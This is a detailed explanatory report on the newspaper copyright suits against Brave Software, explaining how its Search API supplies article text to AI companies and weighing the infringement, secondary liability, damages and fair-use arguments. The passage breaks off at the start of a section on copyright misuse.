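# The allegation that Brave's Search API delivered paywalled New York Times articles to AI firms

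## The lawsuits and how a search index supplies text to AI models

The New York Times alleges that Brave Software, the San Francisco company that makes the Brave browser and search engine, copies Times articles, including paywalled ones, and sells AI companies access to the text. Brave's Search API is a paid service that lets other companies' software query its search engine. In the Times's own test, the API returned 1,291 of the 1,295 words in one Times story.

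The Times sued on November 2, 2026 in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, in Manhattan (case 26-cv-9549). The publishers of three other papers, the Chicago Tribune, the Orlando Sentinel and the New York Daily News, brought a separate suit in the same court a few hours later (26-cv-9554), according to *New York Times and three other US papers sue Brave* (Stanciuc, 2026). Their complaint is 69 pages long, according to *New York Times, Chicago Tribune Sue Brave Over AI Copyright Claims* (Katz, 2026). Both suits name Brave Software, Inc. as the only defendant, make the same five claims (three of them for copyright infringement) and demand a jury trial.

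Steven Lieberman of the Washington firm Rothwell, Figg, Ernst & Manbeck signed both complaints. They share most of their wording, according to Rijo (2026), in *New York Times and three papers sue Brave over AI answers*, so where they agree, they shouldn't count as two independent accounts. The newspapers name Anthropic, Perplexity, Mistral, xAI and Cohere as buyers of the text. None of the five is a defendant, and Brave did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Brave Sued by NYT, Daily News, Tribune, Sentinel* (2026).

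Brave had not answered in court when Rijo wrote on November 3, and press coverage up to December 4 mentions no answer, motion or ruling since. The complaints' claims about Brave's conduct therefore remain allegations. A similar dispute between Brave and News Corp, the owner of the Wall Street Journal, might have produced an earlier ruling, but the two companies dropped all their claims against each other in early December on undisclosed terms. They did so with prejudice, so neither can bring the claims again. Katz (2026) noted in *News Corp Ends Legal Battle With Brave Over AI Copyright Claims* that the four newspapers' suits continue.

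### From a newspaper's server to a chatbot's answer

A language model on its own has no information about yesterday's news, because its developer finished training it weeks or months earlier. AI companies therefore connect the model to a search engine. Few of them want to build one, so most pay to use another company's.

In an invented example, a local paper called the Millbrook Courier publishes a 1,200-word investigation into the closing of the town's Ash Street bridge. The next day, someone asks a chatbot why the bridge is closed.

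The article has to be in the search engine before anyone searches for it. A crawler, a program that automatically visits and copies web pages, requests the article's address from the Courier's server much as a browser would, and the server sends back HTML, the text and code that make up the page. If the Courier has a paywall, which reserves some or all of an article for paying or registered readers, the server may send the crawler the complete text or just the opening paragraphs. The difference matters because the later steps can supply only text that reached the search engine. Brave says its data comes mainly from its own crawler, along with anonymous signals from browser users who opt in to the Web Discovery Project.

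The copy goes into the Brave index, Brave's searchable collection of stored web pages. A search index works a little like the index at the back of a book. It records which pages contain each term, so that software can find the bridge story without reading billions of pages. To show an excerpt, the search engine also has to keep the text.

When the question arrives, the chatbot's software turns it into a query, such as "Ash Street bridge Millbrook closed why", and sends it to Brave with a few settings and an access key that identifies the paying customer. One setting caps the length of the reply in tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. An example on Brave's product page sets the cap at 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words, enough to hold the Courier's whole investigation twice. Customers can choose any cap from 1,000 tokens to about 33,000, or roughly 25,000 words.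 The cap applies to the whole reply, which normally draws on several pages, so it doesn't show how much of any one article Brave returns.

Brave processes a request differently depending on which part of the API the customer uses. LLM Context is the part built for language models, and Brave (2026) explained how it works when launching it on February 12, 2026. An ordinary search of the index first finds the most relevant pages. Brave's software then reduces each page's raw HTML to clean text and cuts the text into chunks, with special handling for tables, computer code, forum discussions and video captions. A ranking system scores the chunks against the query, and the reply includes the best ones, up to the customer's cap.

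The text that a customer receives almost certainly comes from the copy that Brave already holds, not from a fresh visit to the Courier's server for every query. Brave says that it digs into the pages "in real time", but by its own figures the extra work adds less than 130 milliseconds to an ordinary search in nine calls out of ten. That is hardly enough time to fetch a batch of pages from other people's websites. Customers can also ask for data showing when Brave last fetched a page.

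A snippet is an excerpt of a page returned with a search result. On a results page meant for people, it is a line or two under a link, enough to help someone decide whether to click. Brave's API customers can request up to five additional excerpts per result, and LLM Context can return even more. In Brave's own sample, the query asks for the tallest mountain in the solar system, which could be answered with one name. The reply includes, from a single Wikipedia article, a table of more than thirty peaks with heights and explanatory notes, followed by a second list of many of the same peaks. The sample shows that a snippet in this product can be long, but it is weak evidence of how the software cuts up a news story written in ordinary paragraphs, because the Wikipedia page is built around a table.

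The reply is structured text that gives each page's address, title and snippets, with a separate section listing each source's site and date. In the bridge case, it might hold six paragraphs of the Courier's investigation, a notice from the town's website and a few lines from a television station. Nine out of ten calls finish in under 600 milliseconds.

Brave's part ends when it sends its reply. The chatbot's software then places the passages in the model's prompt, next to the user's question and usually with an instruction to answer from them. The model writes that inspectors found corrosion in two supports and that the town hopes to reopen the bridge in spring. Brave's reply includes the web address of the Courier's article, so the chatbot can link to it, but the company that runs the chatbot decides whether it does.

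### Grounding and training

In this example, the software used the Courier's article for grounding, which means giving a language model retrieved text to base its answer on. Grounding is also called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It doesn't change the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Nothing of the article remains in the model after the conversation ends, so if another user asks about the bridge tomorrow, the software has to search again or, if its contract allows, reuse a saved result.

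Training means using a body of text to adjust those parameters. To train a model on the Courier's archive, a developer would first need to collect and keep copies of the articles. The finished model might then answer questions about the bridge without contacting Brave, but it could garble the details because it would be relying on its adjusted parameters and not on the articles themselves.

Training a model on news articles and retrieving them through search for a chatbot involve different copies, made at different times and kept for different periods. People often confuse the two when they talk about AI companies "using" journalism. An AI company could easily do one without the other, so evidence that it buys search results for its chatbot is not evidence that it trains on them.

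Brave said in its marketing that customers most often used the API for "training and grounding" some of the largest language models, according to Stanciuc. The small news site Novaknown adds in *New York Times Sues Brave Over Selling Its Articles to AI Companies* (2026) that Brave listed training foundation models among the uses of a later product, its AI Grounding API. Under the standard contract, customers get text for grounding, but according to the questions and answers on Brave's current product page, they need a custom plan to store results or train on them.

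### How Brave came to sell its index

Brave bought a search engine named Tailcat in 2021 and built Brave Search on it. According to Neowin's *Brave Search will no longer access Microsoft's Bing API for results*, Bing supplied about seven percent of the new engine's results until Brave stopped using it, partly because Brave feared the Bing service might not continue. From then on, every result came from an index that Brave controlled and could sell access to.

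Brave opened the Search API in May 2023. Customers could make 2,000 queries a month for free, and paid plans started at $3 per 1,000 queries, according to Slashdot's *Brave Releases Its Search API*. Brave told developers at the launch that anyone could create an account and start testing within minutes. This open access also helps publishers, since a newspaper can sign up and query the service for its own stories.

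Over the next two years the price came to depend on how the buyer planned to use the results. In October 2025 Brave's documentation offered plans for ordinary search applications at $3 and $5 per 1,000 requests. Search Engine Journal's coverage of the AI Grounding API, which Novaknown dates to August 2025, listed plans with "rights to use in AI apps" at $5 and $9. The software review site TrustRadius, in its listing *Brave Search API*, gives a starting price of $26 for a plan that includes the right to store results. TrustRadius labels its prices as monthly, but its other figures match Brave's prices per 1,000 requests, so the $26 is probably also per 1,000.

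The entry price rose from $3 to $5 with permission to put the text into an AI product, and to $26 with permission to keep it as well. Some of the increase may have paid for richer results, but the plan names suggest that much of it paid for permission to use and store text mostly written by other people. It is unclear which plan includes storage rights. According to a question-and-answer panel on the marketplace of AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, they come with the "Data for AI" plan, but TrustRadius lists them as a separate and much more expensive product.

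In February 2026 Brave replaced these pricing tiers with two main plans. Search costs $5 per 1,000 requests and covers web results, news, images and LLM Context. Answers costs $4 per 1,000 searches plus $5 per million tokens, and returns an answer that Brave's system writes from search results. Each plan includes $5 of free credit a month, and large customers can negotiate their own terms. Brave's *Getting started* page still listed these prices in late November 2026. The Courier query would have cost half a cent under the Search plan. Brave charges for Search by the request, so a customer who asks for 33,000 tokens pays the same as one who asks for 1,000.

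Brave also uses LLM Context in its own chatbot, Ask Brave, which produces over 22 million answers a day. Brave has cited the chatbot as proof that good search data can make up for a weaker model. In November 2025, it put 1,500 real user queries to Ask Brave and four rivals and had two of Anthropic's Claude models judge the answers in pairs. Ask Brave, running on the freely available model Qwen3, won 49 percent of its comparisons, while Grok won 60 percent and ChatGPT won 24 percent. Ask Brave came first when Brave repeated the test in June 2026.

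Brave's test doesn't establish its conclusion that the text a model receives is likely the most significant factor in the quality of its answers. The five products differed in their models and instructions as well as their search data, and Brave was testing its own product. A better experiment would have given Qwen3 the same questions with two different search services. Still, the comparison suggests that Brave believes it is selling the quality of the retrieved text.

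Demand for Brave's API grew quickly, partly because competitors were leaving the market. Microsoft closed Bing's public API in August 2025, and Google will shut down its Custom Search JSON API on January 1, 2027. In a post of February 24, 2026, Brave (2026) reported that its API received billions of calls a week and supplied live search data to most of the ten leading language models, some of which used no other search index. The post charts growth only relative to early 2024, without absolute numbers. By early December 2026, Brave's product page listed a total of 150 billion queries answered.

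These volumes are hard to reconcile with the list price. Two billion calls a week at $5 per 1,000 would bring in more than $500 million a year, whereas the newspapers put Brave's entire revenue for the previous year at more than $100 million, according to Novaknown. That revenue figure is a minimum, usage was lower in 2025, and some of the calls may be to cheaper services, such as autosuggest at $5 per 10,000. But the most likely explanation is that the biggest customers pay well under the list price, which would make $5 per 1,000 a poor guide to what an AI company pays Brave for access to the news.

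Brave put the size of the index at 40 billion pages in the February 2026 post. Stanciuc, reporting on the newspapers' complaints a little over eight months later, put it at more than 30 billion. The lower figure is probably older, and 40 billion is in any case more than 30 billion. Brave says it adds or refreshes over 100 million pages a day. At 100 million a day, one pass through the whole index would take 400 days, so Brave must return to some pages far more often than to others. News pages are probably among those it revisits often, since customers can restrict a search to the last 24 hours.

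## The newspapers' case: Brave resells their journalism

The four newspapers call Brave "a burglar that misappropriates the content of publishers" and an AI "fence", or dealer in stolen goods. Rijo found the passage in both complaints. The burglary refers to copying content into Brave's index, and the fencing refers to selling the text through the Search API. The newspapers call the AI companies that buy it "knowing receivers".

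Lieberman, the newspapers' lawyer, made a more commercial version of the argument in a statement that Stanciuc quotes. He argued that AI companies are now desperate to avoid getting caught taking news from publishers, so Brave is selling them "a back door". He added, "Buying stolen goods secondhand doesn't make them legitimate." The Times has already sued OpenAI and Perplexity, and the three other papers are among the publishers suing OpenAI and Microsoft. Winning those cases would be worth less if any AI company could get the same text from a search supplier for half a cent a query, which is probably part of why the newspapers are suing Brave.

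The comparison with stolen goods goes further than copyright law does. In *Dowling v. United States* (1985), the Supreme Court refused to treat bootleg Elvis Presley records as stolen property under a federal law against moving stolen goods across state lines. The Court reasoned that an infringer doesn't wholly deprive the owner of the use of the copyright. A company is liable for infringement only if it copies the work, distributes it or does something else that the Copyright Act reserves to the owner, or if it is responsible for someone who does. Dealing with an infringer isn't enough by itself. So the newspapers need to prove particular acts of copying, and it matters who performed each one.

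### No permission and no payment

Brave never asked the three papers for permission or paid them, according to the passages of their complaint in Slashdot's *The New York Times Sues Brave Web Browser For AI Scraping* (2026). Times spokesperson Graham James also said that Brave had "ignored repeated requests by The Times to stop its infringing conduct", but he gave no dates and did not describe the requests.

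News Corp made a better documented demand. On February 27, 2025, it sent Brave's chief executive, Brendan Eich, a letter demanding that Brave stop using News Corp's articles and reply within fourteen days. Thirteen days later, Brave sued, asking the court to declare its conduct lawful. This account comes from News Corp's *Defendants’ Answer and Counterclaims* (2026), filed on July 21, 2026, after Brave had dropped its first suit and brought a second.

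News Corp also alleged that Brave began removing News Corp's websites from its search results at about the time of the first suit. If so, the four newspapers can cite the removal as evidence that Brave can leave a publisher out when it wants to. By News Corp's account, Brave was still delivering Times text in July 2026.

Some of these publishers have been complaining about Brave for a decade. In April 2016, the New York Times Company and Tribune Publishing were among seventeen newspaper publishers that signed a joint cease-and-desist letter to Eich. The letter was about Brave's plan to replace the ads on their pages with its own, not about search, but it explains some of the hostility in the complaints.

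The three papers allege, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, that Brave "has made more than $100 million by copying and reselling publishers' work", while "publishers have received nothing". The first claim is much harder to establish than the second. News Corp cited a press report that put the whole company's annualized revenue (a recent period's income scaled up to a year) at about $100 million by 2025, and the newspapers' figure may well have a similar origin. Brave also earns money from advertising in its browser, and nobody outside the company has published a breakdown.

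News Corp believed that the API explained most of the growth. Brave's revenue from advertising and its cryptocurrency was estimated at only $20 million for 2022 and $26 million for 2023, and Brave launched the API in May 2023, so the timing fits. But even if all of the increase came from the API, customers were paying to search tens of billions of pages, most of which are not newspaper articles. The $100 million is better treated as the approximate size of Brave's business than as its revenue from news.

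The newspapers' financial complaint doesn't depend on that figure. They argue that Brave's sales could reduce their income from subscriptions, advertising and licensing, according to Katz. The threat to licensing is the most direct, because some AI companies do pay publishers for articles. Stempel (2026), writing for Reuters, quotes News Corp as saying that the more Brave sells, "the less incentive AI companies have to negotiate licenses with the publishers". News Corp argues that Brave can charge so little because it pays no reporters, editors or fact-checkers.

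### Where News Corp drew the line between search and resale

Publishers have let search engines copy their pages for decades, and most want the readers search engines send. Any publisher that sues one therefore has to explain what has changed. News Corp gave the clearest explanation in its July filing. No court will rule on that explanation because News Corp and Brave have dropped their claims against each other, but the four newspapers can make the same argument.

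News Corp says a lawful search engine lets website owners block its crawler, stores what it finds in a searchable index, and shows people a brief snippet, "traditionally around 50 words", next to a link to the source. News Corp did not object when Brave launched a search engine that mostly worked this way, though it complains that Brave hid its crawler from the start.

News Corp objected to the API, through which Brave sold extra snippets of about 250 words each, roughly five times the traditional length, to businesses that could put the text into their own products. News Corp said that letting a search engine copy articles to help people find them does not give it permission to sell the articles to AI companies. It also accused Brave of granting customers rights to use and store text when Brave had no authority to grant them.

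This distinction is sensible but leaves some questions open. Fifty words is a customary limit that no statute mentions. News Corp's distinction also combines the length of the excerpt, the presence of a link and the identity of the buyer, so it is unclear whether News Corp would accept a 50-word excerpt sold to an AI company, or a 250-word excerpt shown free to a reader. The buyer seems to have mattered most, because News Corp confined its counterclaims to Brave's products for businesses and repeatedly complained that Brave was selling to the same companies that News Corp licenses to. Brave's replies do include a link, but the publisher has no assurance that a person will see it.

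The index raises a harder problem because Brave's free search page and its API draw on the same stored copies. A copy that News Corp would tolerate for search is also the one Brave sells from, and a court would have to decide whether Brave may keep it for one purpose but not the other. The four newspapers claim more broadly that the copies Brave made to build its index infringe. If they won on that claim and the ruling weren't limited by purpose, it would threaten ordinary search engines too, which is one reason to expect a court to look for a narrower ruling.

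### The five claims, and the three that reach the API

The first claim in each complaint is direct copyright infringement, meaning that Brave itself made or distributed unauthorized copies. According to Rijo, one part of this claim covers the copies Brave made for its index, and the other covers the copies it delivered through its chatbot Ask Brave, its API and its browser. The second and third claims, contributory and vicarious infringement, would make Brave responsible for copying by others, including the AI companies that use the API.

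The fourth claim, under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, is that Brave circumvents the newspapers' access controls through its browser's paywall blocker. The fifth, under New York law, is that Brave unjustly enriches itself by blocking the newspapers' advertising and selling its own.

Direct infringement is the simplest of the three copyright claims to prove. The newspapers must show that they own the copyright in an article and that Brave copied protected parts of it. They don't have to show that Brave knew the copying was unlawful or intended harm, although both can affect the size of an award. If they succeed, Brave must justify the copying, most likely as fair use.

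The Times's test is evidence for both parts of the claim. The API returned almost all of one story, so Brave must have obtained, held and delivered a copy of that text. News Corp similarly argued that Brave had to store complete article pages, since it could return whichever passages suited a query.

Brave may answer that its customers make the delivered copies. Federal courts in New York require "volitional conduct" for direct infringement, meaning that the defendant must do the copying itself. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, whose rulings bind the Manhattan court, held that a customer who pressed record on a cable company's remote video recorder made the copy, and the company did not. Perplexity is already making a version of this argument against the Times and the Chicago Tribune, which have sued it in the same Manhattan court.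 Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Seeks to Trim NYT, Chicago Tribune Copyright Suits* (2026) reports that Perplexity contends any infringing answers result from users' queries and not from "any volitional conduct by Perplexity".

The argument would probably help Brave less than it helped the cable company, because a viewer with a video recorder picks the program, while an API customer only sends a question. Brave's software then picks the articles, cuts them into passages and selects the passages to send. News Corp stressed that Brave alone decided how much of an article went into each snippet. The argument doesn't cover the copies in the index, which Brave's crawler makes before any customer sends a question. Perplexity also blames "litigation-driven" behavior for the outputs, and Brave could similarly object that the Times wrote its query to extract one particular story. That would be a fair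 point about how often such replies occur, but Brave would still have copied the story in the test.

### Why the customers' copying needs a separate theory

Brave's direct infringement would cover only the copies Brave makes itself. In the imaginary Millbrook Courier example, those are the bridge story in the index and the six paragraphs in the reply. The chatbot company then makes further copies on its own computers when it puts the paragraphs into a prompt and perhaps saves them, trains a model on them, or repeats them to a user. The newspapers have not sued the chatbot companies in these cases, so they can hold Brave responsible for the later copying only through secondary liability, which is responsibility for another party's infringement.

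Secondary liability requires that somebody else infringed, so the newspapers would have to prove what Anthropic or Mistral did with the text, mostly from records those companies hold. They would also have to defeat any fair use defense the customer could have raised, because Brave can't be secondarily liable for helping a chatbot company place a passage in a prompt if doing so is fair use.

Seven months before the newspapers sued, *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* made contributory infringement much harder to prove. Sony and other music companies had sued Cox, an internet provider whose subscribers were sharing pirated songs. Cox had received more than 163,000 infringement notices in two years, and the music companies argued that it was liable because it kept serving customers it knew to be infringing. A jury awarded them $1 billion. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Clarifies Limits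 of Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* recounts that the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit upheld the contributory finding, holding that supplying a product knowing that the recipient would use it to infringe was enough.

The Supreme Court reversed on March 25, 2026. Justice Thomas wrote for seven justices, while Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed only with the result (Crouch 2026, *Knowledge Isn't Enough*). A provider is now contributorily liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing either that the provider induced infringement, for example by actively encouraging it, or that it sold a service tailored to infringement. A service is "tailored" to infringement if it has no substantial noninfringing uses, according to Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook*.

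The Search API would probably pass that last test. Customers use it to find government notices, software documentation, Wikipedia articles and many other pages that they can lawfully copy or link to. The newspapers might ask the court to look only at the plans that offered long excerpts with storage rights, but those plans also returned pages whose owners allow copying.

The newspapers have more evidence for inducement. Cox sold general internet access, whereas Brave advertised "training and grounding" as leading uses of its API, and its premium plans let customers "[c]ache/store data to train AI models", according to the plan terms that News Corp quoted. Brave therefore did much more than know that some customers might train on the text. The newspapers appear to have drafted their claims with this in mind, since Rijo describes their theory as one of inducing and supplying infringement. But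 encouraging customers to train on web pages is inducement only if the training infringes, so this claim also depends on whether the training is fair use.

The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability In Cox* (2026), expects the decision to have profound implications for a wide range of online businesses. Brave should benefit less than most, because the decision did not change direct liability. Unlike Cox, which carried whatever its subscribers chose to send, Brave collects text, stores it and selects the passages it sells, and those acts expose it to direct liability. News Corp's counterclaims, filed four months after *Cox*, consisted of two counts of direct infringement, one for the copies that went into Brave's products and one for the copies that came out.

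Vicarious infringement doesn't depend on intent. A company is vicariously liable if it has the right and ability to supervise the infringer and a direct financial interest in the infringement. This standard still holds because the Supreme Court considered only contributory infringement in *Cox*. The music companies had already lost their vicarious infringement claim in the Fourth Circuit, because Cox's subscribers paid the same flat fee whether or not they pirated music.

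The newspapers say that Brave controls its products and profits from each API response. Charging by the request ties Brave's income to use more closely than a flat fee would. But Brave earns the same half cent for a response full of Times text as for one quoting the town's website, and the newspapers would need to show that the news is part of what draws customers. It is also uncertain whether Brave can supervise what its customers do. Brave can cancel a customer's access key or drop a publisher from the index, but once it has sent the text, it has little beyond the contract to control how the customer uses it.

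The newspapers' case over the API therefore rests mainly on claims of direct infringement. The secondary claims matter most for training and long-term storage, where Brave's customers, not Brave, do the copying.

### What the newspapers could recover

The Copyright Act lets a copyright owner choose statutory damages instead of proving its actual losses and the infringer's profits. A court or jury sets an amount between $750 and $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. News Corp asked for up to $150,000 "for each infringement", but the Act allows only one award per work, however many times the defendant copied or delivered it.

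The total depends heavily on what counts as a work. The three papers list their registrations by issue: more than 9,000 for the Daily News, 15,000 for the Chicago Tribune and 8,500 for the Orlando Sentinel, or about 32,500 altogether. Rijo reports that the papers count over 2 million articles in those issues. Multiplying the issue and article counts by the statutory amounts gives the following totals.

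| Award per work | 32,500 issues | 2 million articles |
|---|---|---|
| $750, the usual minimum | $24.4 million | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000, the maximum without willfulness | $975 million | $60 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum for willful infringement | $4.9 billion | $300 billion |

This calculation assumes that Brave infringed every registered work, which nobody has shown, so it is not a forecast. Defining a work as an article rather than an issue multiplies any award by about 62. Even the smallest total for articles is about fifteen times Brave's reported annual revenue.

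The statute treats all the parts of a compilation as one work, and a newspaper issue is a compilation of articles. The Second Circuit applies this strictly. In *Bryant v. Media Right Productions* (2010), it allowed only one award per album, even though each song could have its own copyright. Several other appeals courts ask whether each part has economic value of its own, a test the Second Circuit rejected.

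That looks bad for the newspapers, but a later decision by the same court may help them. In *EMI Christian Music Group v. MP3tunes* (2016), it upheld separate awards for songs that the record companies had also sold individually. The test is whether the owner issued the works separately or together. Newspapers print their articles together, but online they publish each one at its own address, and Brave's crawler copied web pages. The newspapers therefore have a respectable argument for counting articles rather than issues, though Brave can reply that they chose to register whole issues.

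The choice between counting by article and counting by issue would matter less if Brave had copied only a few articles from each issue. If the newspapers could prove that Brave copied 20,000 articles, each from a different issue, either method would produce 20,000 awards, worth a total of $15 million at the minimum and $3 billion at the maximum. Counting by article would produce a total dozens of times larger only if Brave had copied dozens of articles from the same issue.

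Some older works will also drop out. At one issue a day, the Tribune's 15,000 issues cover about 41 years, and many of the older articles may never have been on a page that Brave crawled. Registration dates can also exclude works, because an owner generally can't collect statutory damages for infringement that began before it registered the work, unless it registered within three months of publication.

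The Times has said it owns more than 10 million registered works. The same multiplication gives $7.5 billion at the minimum and $1.5 trillion at the maximum, which is far more than a company of Brave's size could pay. But juries sometimes award large amounts per work. The $1 billion verdict against Cox came to nearly $100,000 for each of about 10,000 songs, before the appeals courts overturned it.

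The size of an award within the range would depend partly on whether the infringement was willful. The ignored requests matter because a company that keeps copying after the owner objects can't easily plead ignorance. Brave could reply that it honestly believed its copying was fair use, and point out that it sued News Corp to establish that.

The newspapers also want an injunction, which may worry Brave more than the minimum award. It could be as broad as the one News Corp requested in its own case, which would forbid unauthorized copying and require Brave to destroy any index that contained News Corp's articles or that Brave could not show to be free of them. Brave could probably delete everything from a newspaper's own website fairly easily, if it did as News Corp described in 2025. Finding copies of the same articles on other websites would be much harder, and News Corp complained that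 Brave had not stopped collecting those.

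## Brave's case: copying and excerpting pages is what search engines do

Neither Brave nor Eich has answered the four newspapers yet, so the best guide to Brave's likely defense is the complaint it filed against News Corp in San Francisco on March 12, 2025 (Brave Software, 2025). Brave asked for a declaratory judgment, a ruling that states the parties' rights, which a company often seeks when it expects a lawsuit. It wanted the court to declare that it had not infringed News Corp's copyrights or broken the terms of use on News Corp's websites, and that News Corp was misusing its copyrights.

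Brave wrote that complaint against a different opponent and about an earlier version of the API, so parts of it apply poorly to the New York cases. But its defense of indexing applies better to them than to News Corp's counterclaims.

### Why Brave says it may copy pages

A search engine has to copy a page before it can include it in search results, and Brave based its defense on this. It called indexing something "which all search engine operators must do to exist" and argued that decades of precedent make it fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission. Brave argued that all four statutory factors favor it because it uses articles to run a search engine rather than publish news, the articles are mostly factual, it takes only what search requires, and its links send readers to the publisher.

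Brave also pointed to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which gave search engines a safe harbor from some copyright claims. It cited the law as a sign of how much Congress valued search, but did not ask the court to apply the safe harbor. That was probably wise, because the provision protects a search engine that links to someone else's infringing page, whereas publishers are complaining about copies that Brave made of their own pages.

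News Corp barely contested the basic point. Its July 2026 answer defined indexing much as Brave had, but wrote that a search engine copies website content as well as discovering and analyzing it, browses with "a designated crawler", and returns results when "an individual consumer" asks for them. The last two details left News Corp free to object that Brave hides its crawler, and to accept search for people while rejecting search for chatbots.

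Brave warned that News Corp's reading of the law would let copyright owners "eliminate search engines". By July 2026 that was an exaggeration, because News Corp's counterclaims covered only Brave's products for businesses. The warning was fairer in March 2025, because News Corp's original letter had complained about the index and demanded that Brave stop accessing its websites. It is also fairer in the New York case, where the newspapers claim that the copies in the index infringe copyright. Brave will probably lead with this argument there.

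Brave said it indexes only what publishers make available to everyone, and never content that is behind a paywall, requires a login, or has a "noindex" tag, which tells search engines to leave a page out. But the complaint states the paywall limit twice, and the second version covers content that a publisher places "only behind a paywall". The word "only" may mean the limit doesn't cover articles that a newspaper hides from readers but shows to search engines.

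### Excerpts for readers and excerpts for chatbots

A search on Brave's website shows one snippet for each site in the results. Brave Software said snippets run to at most 300 characters, or about 50 words, and defended them as previews that help people choose which link to follow. News Corp disputed little of this. It calls 50 words the traditional length, and it admitted that snippets on certain search engines may help users find pages and send traffic to publishers.

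Brave said that a chatbot using its API may receive up to five snippets per website, including "alternate snippets for AI" that people searching on Brave never see. Five 300-character snippets total about 250 words, roughly the length News Corp gives for a single extra snippet.

Brave also said that each snippet averages less than 1 percent of the content it comes from, which can't be typical of news. A page would have to be longer than about 5,000 words for a snippet of the maximum length to be less than 1 percent of it. One such snippet would be about 4 percent of the 1,295-word story in the Times's test, and five would be about 19 percent. Brave's average may reflect very long pages elsewhere on the web, or snippets well below the maximum length, but a court will want the figure for newspaper articles.

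Brave told the California court that its search results do not give users the full text of any web page. The Times's test, if accurate, contradicts that as a description of the API in 2026, because 1,291 words is about five times what five snippets could hold. A change in the product might explain the discrepancy, since Brave launched LLM Context, which gives much larger replies, eleven months after it filed the complaint. Brave's statement could then have been true in March 2025, but that would not be a defense to what the Times found. News Corp disputes that the statement was true even then, alleging that before March 2025 the API reproduced an entire New York Post article with minimal changes.

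Brave defended giving chatbots excerpts by arguing that the API lets a chatbot "step into the shoes of a Brave search engine user". The chatbot sends a query, reads the results and uses them to give an accurate, current answer. Brave called this "legally no different" from ordinary search.

The comparison has some force, since a person who searches for the Ash Street bridge, reads a few excerpts and tells a neighbor why it closed has infringed nobody's copyright. But by Brave's own description, the API gives chatbots text that people using the search page don't get, which weakens the comparison. Brave's claim that it sends readers to publishers also applies less to chatbots, whose users may never see the link.

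Brave described selling search access to chatbots as "another traditional search engine monetization avenue" that Google and Bing also use. Soon afterward it said that, "[u]nlike other search engines", it offers access to anyone who signs up. One of the news articles it cited as evidence of industry practice reported that Microsoft had ordered rival chatbot makers to stop using Bing's search data. Google and Microsoft do supply their own chatbots from their own search engines, but selling page text to other companies' chatbots was too new and too contested in 2025 to call traditional.

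Brave argued more persuasively that its API does not compete with News Corp, which may license articles for training but offers nothing like a live search service. News Corp responded that its deals with OpenAI and Meta cover current articles as well as archives. If so, an AI company could get the text of this morning's Wall Street Journal from either seller, but only Brave would also search billions of other pages. The API could therefore be both a new service and a competitor to News Corp's licenses.

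Throughout the complaint, Brave defended the API as a service for inference, when a chatbot produces its answer. It did not defend the premium plans that let customers store results to train models.

### Whether Brave sells "output" or "content"

Brave first had to defend those plans in 2023, after Alex Ivanovs accused it in a July 16 article on Stack Diary of selling copyrighted data for AI training. Plagiarism Today's *Is Brave Selling Your Site's Content to Train AIs?* later examined the accusation. Search Engine Journal quotes Ivanovs's complaint that customers could ingest copyrighted material through the API, "to which they also assign you 'rights.'"

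Josep Pujol, Brave's head of search, answered that customers were buying rights to "the output of the API request", "not rights to content, copyrighted or not". In a statement that Novaknown quotes, he said Brave was entitled to "monetize and put terms of service on the output of its search engine", and that its use of page content was "a standard and expected feature of all search engines". According to VPNCentral's *Brave Browser Criticized for Allegedly Selling Copyrighted Data*, Ivanovs countered that the output and the content are the same thing. Three years later, News Corp called Pujol's distinction "a sleight of hand".

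Pujol was partly right. In the Millbrook Courier example, Brave's software picked six paragraphs out of the bridge story, cleaned them up and ranked them against text from other websites. Brave can charge for that work and attach conditions to it, but the words still belong to the Courier. Similarly, under the Copyright Act, someone who compiles existing material can own a copyright in what they added but gains no rights in the material itself. Brave could not have sold rights to the articles.

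But this doesn't answer the infringement charge, which depends on what Brave copies and delivers, not on how its contracts describe the sale. For example, a shop that photocopies a novel is still copying it, even if it sells the copies "without rights to the content".

Pujol's distinction works best for short excerpts on a free search page and worst for the long ones that Brave sells. Without the publishers' words, an ordinary results page would still be a useful ranked list of links. The reply about the bridge would be only a few addresses, titles and dates, which the chatbot couldn't use to explain why the bridge closed. In the Times's test, nearly the whole article would disappear.

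If the "storage rights" in a premium plan are not rights to content, they amount to a promise that Brave itself won't object when a customer keeps the text. An AI company that stores the Courier's article still has no permission from the Courier, and would need its own fair use defense if the Courier sued.

### Website terms

News Corp's terms of service prohibit scraping, which means automatically extracting data from web pages, and its letter accused Brave of breaking them. Some of the terms were browse-wrap, which a website treats as binding on anyone who visits, and others were click-wrap, which a visitor accepts by clicking a button. Brave replied that it had never agreed to the terms and that neither type had formed a contract with it.

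Brave also argued that federal copyright law preempts, or overrides, any such contract claim, because a ban on copying articles duplicates what copyright does. News Corp denied this and said Brave had violated its terms, but it brought no contract claim of its own.

The four newspapers haven't brought one either, perhaps because the Second Circuit has accepted an argument much like Brave's. In *ML Genius Holdings v. Google* (2022), a lyrics website claimed that Google had broken the site's terms of service by copying its transcriptions. The court held that the Copyright Act preempted the claim.

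Preemption could still matter in New York, because the newspapers' unjust enrichment claim also rests on state law. The newspapers seem to have prepared for this, since Rijo reports that both complaints describe the claim as one that "does not depend on any copying, reproduction, or distribution" of their articles. The unjust enrichment claim concerns the advertising that Brave blocks and replaces, so the claims about the API would remain even if Brave defeated it.

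Brave should perhaps be careful with this argument, because it also uses contract terms to restrict copying. If copyright law overrides the Courier's ban on scraping, an API customer could argue that it also overrides Brave's ban on storing results without a suitable plan. The customer's case would be harder in one respect, because the customer signed up for an account and accepted Brave's terms.

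### Copyright misuse and Google's dominance

Brave's most aggressive claim was copyright misuse, a defense that prevents an owner from enforcing a copyright while using it to control something that copyright doesn't cover. The owner keeps the copyright and can enforce it again once the misuse and its effects have ended.

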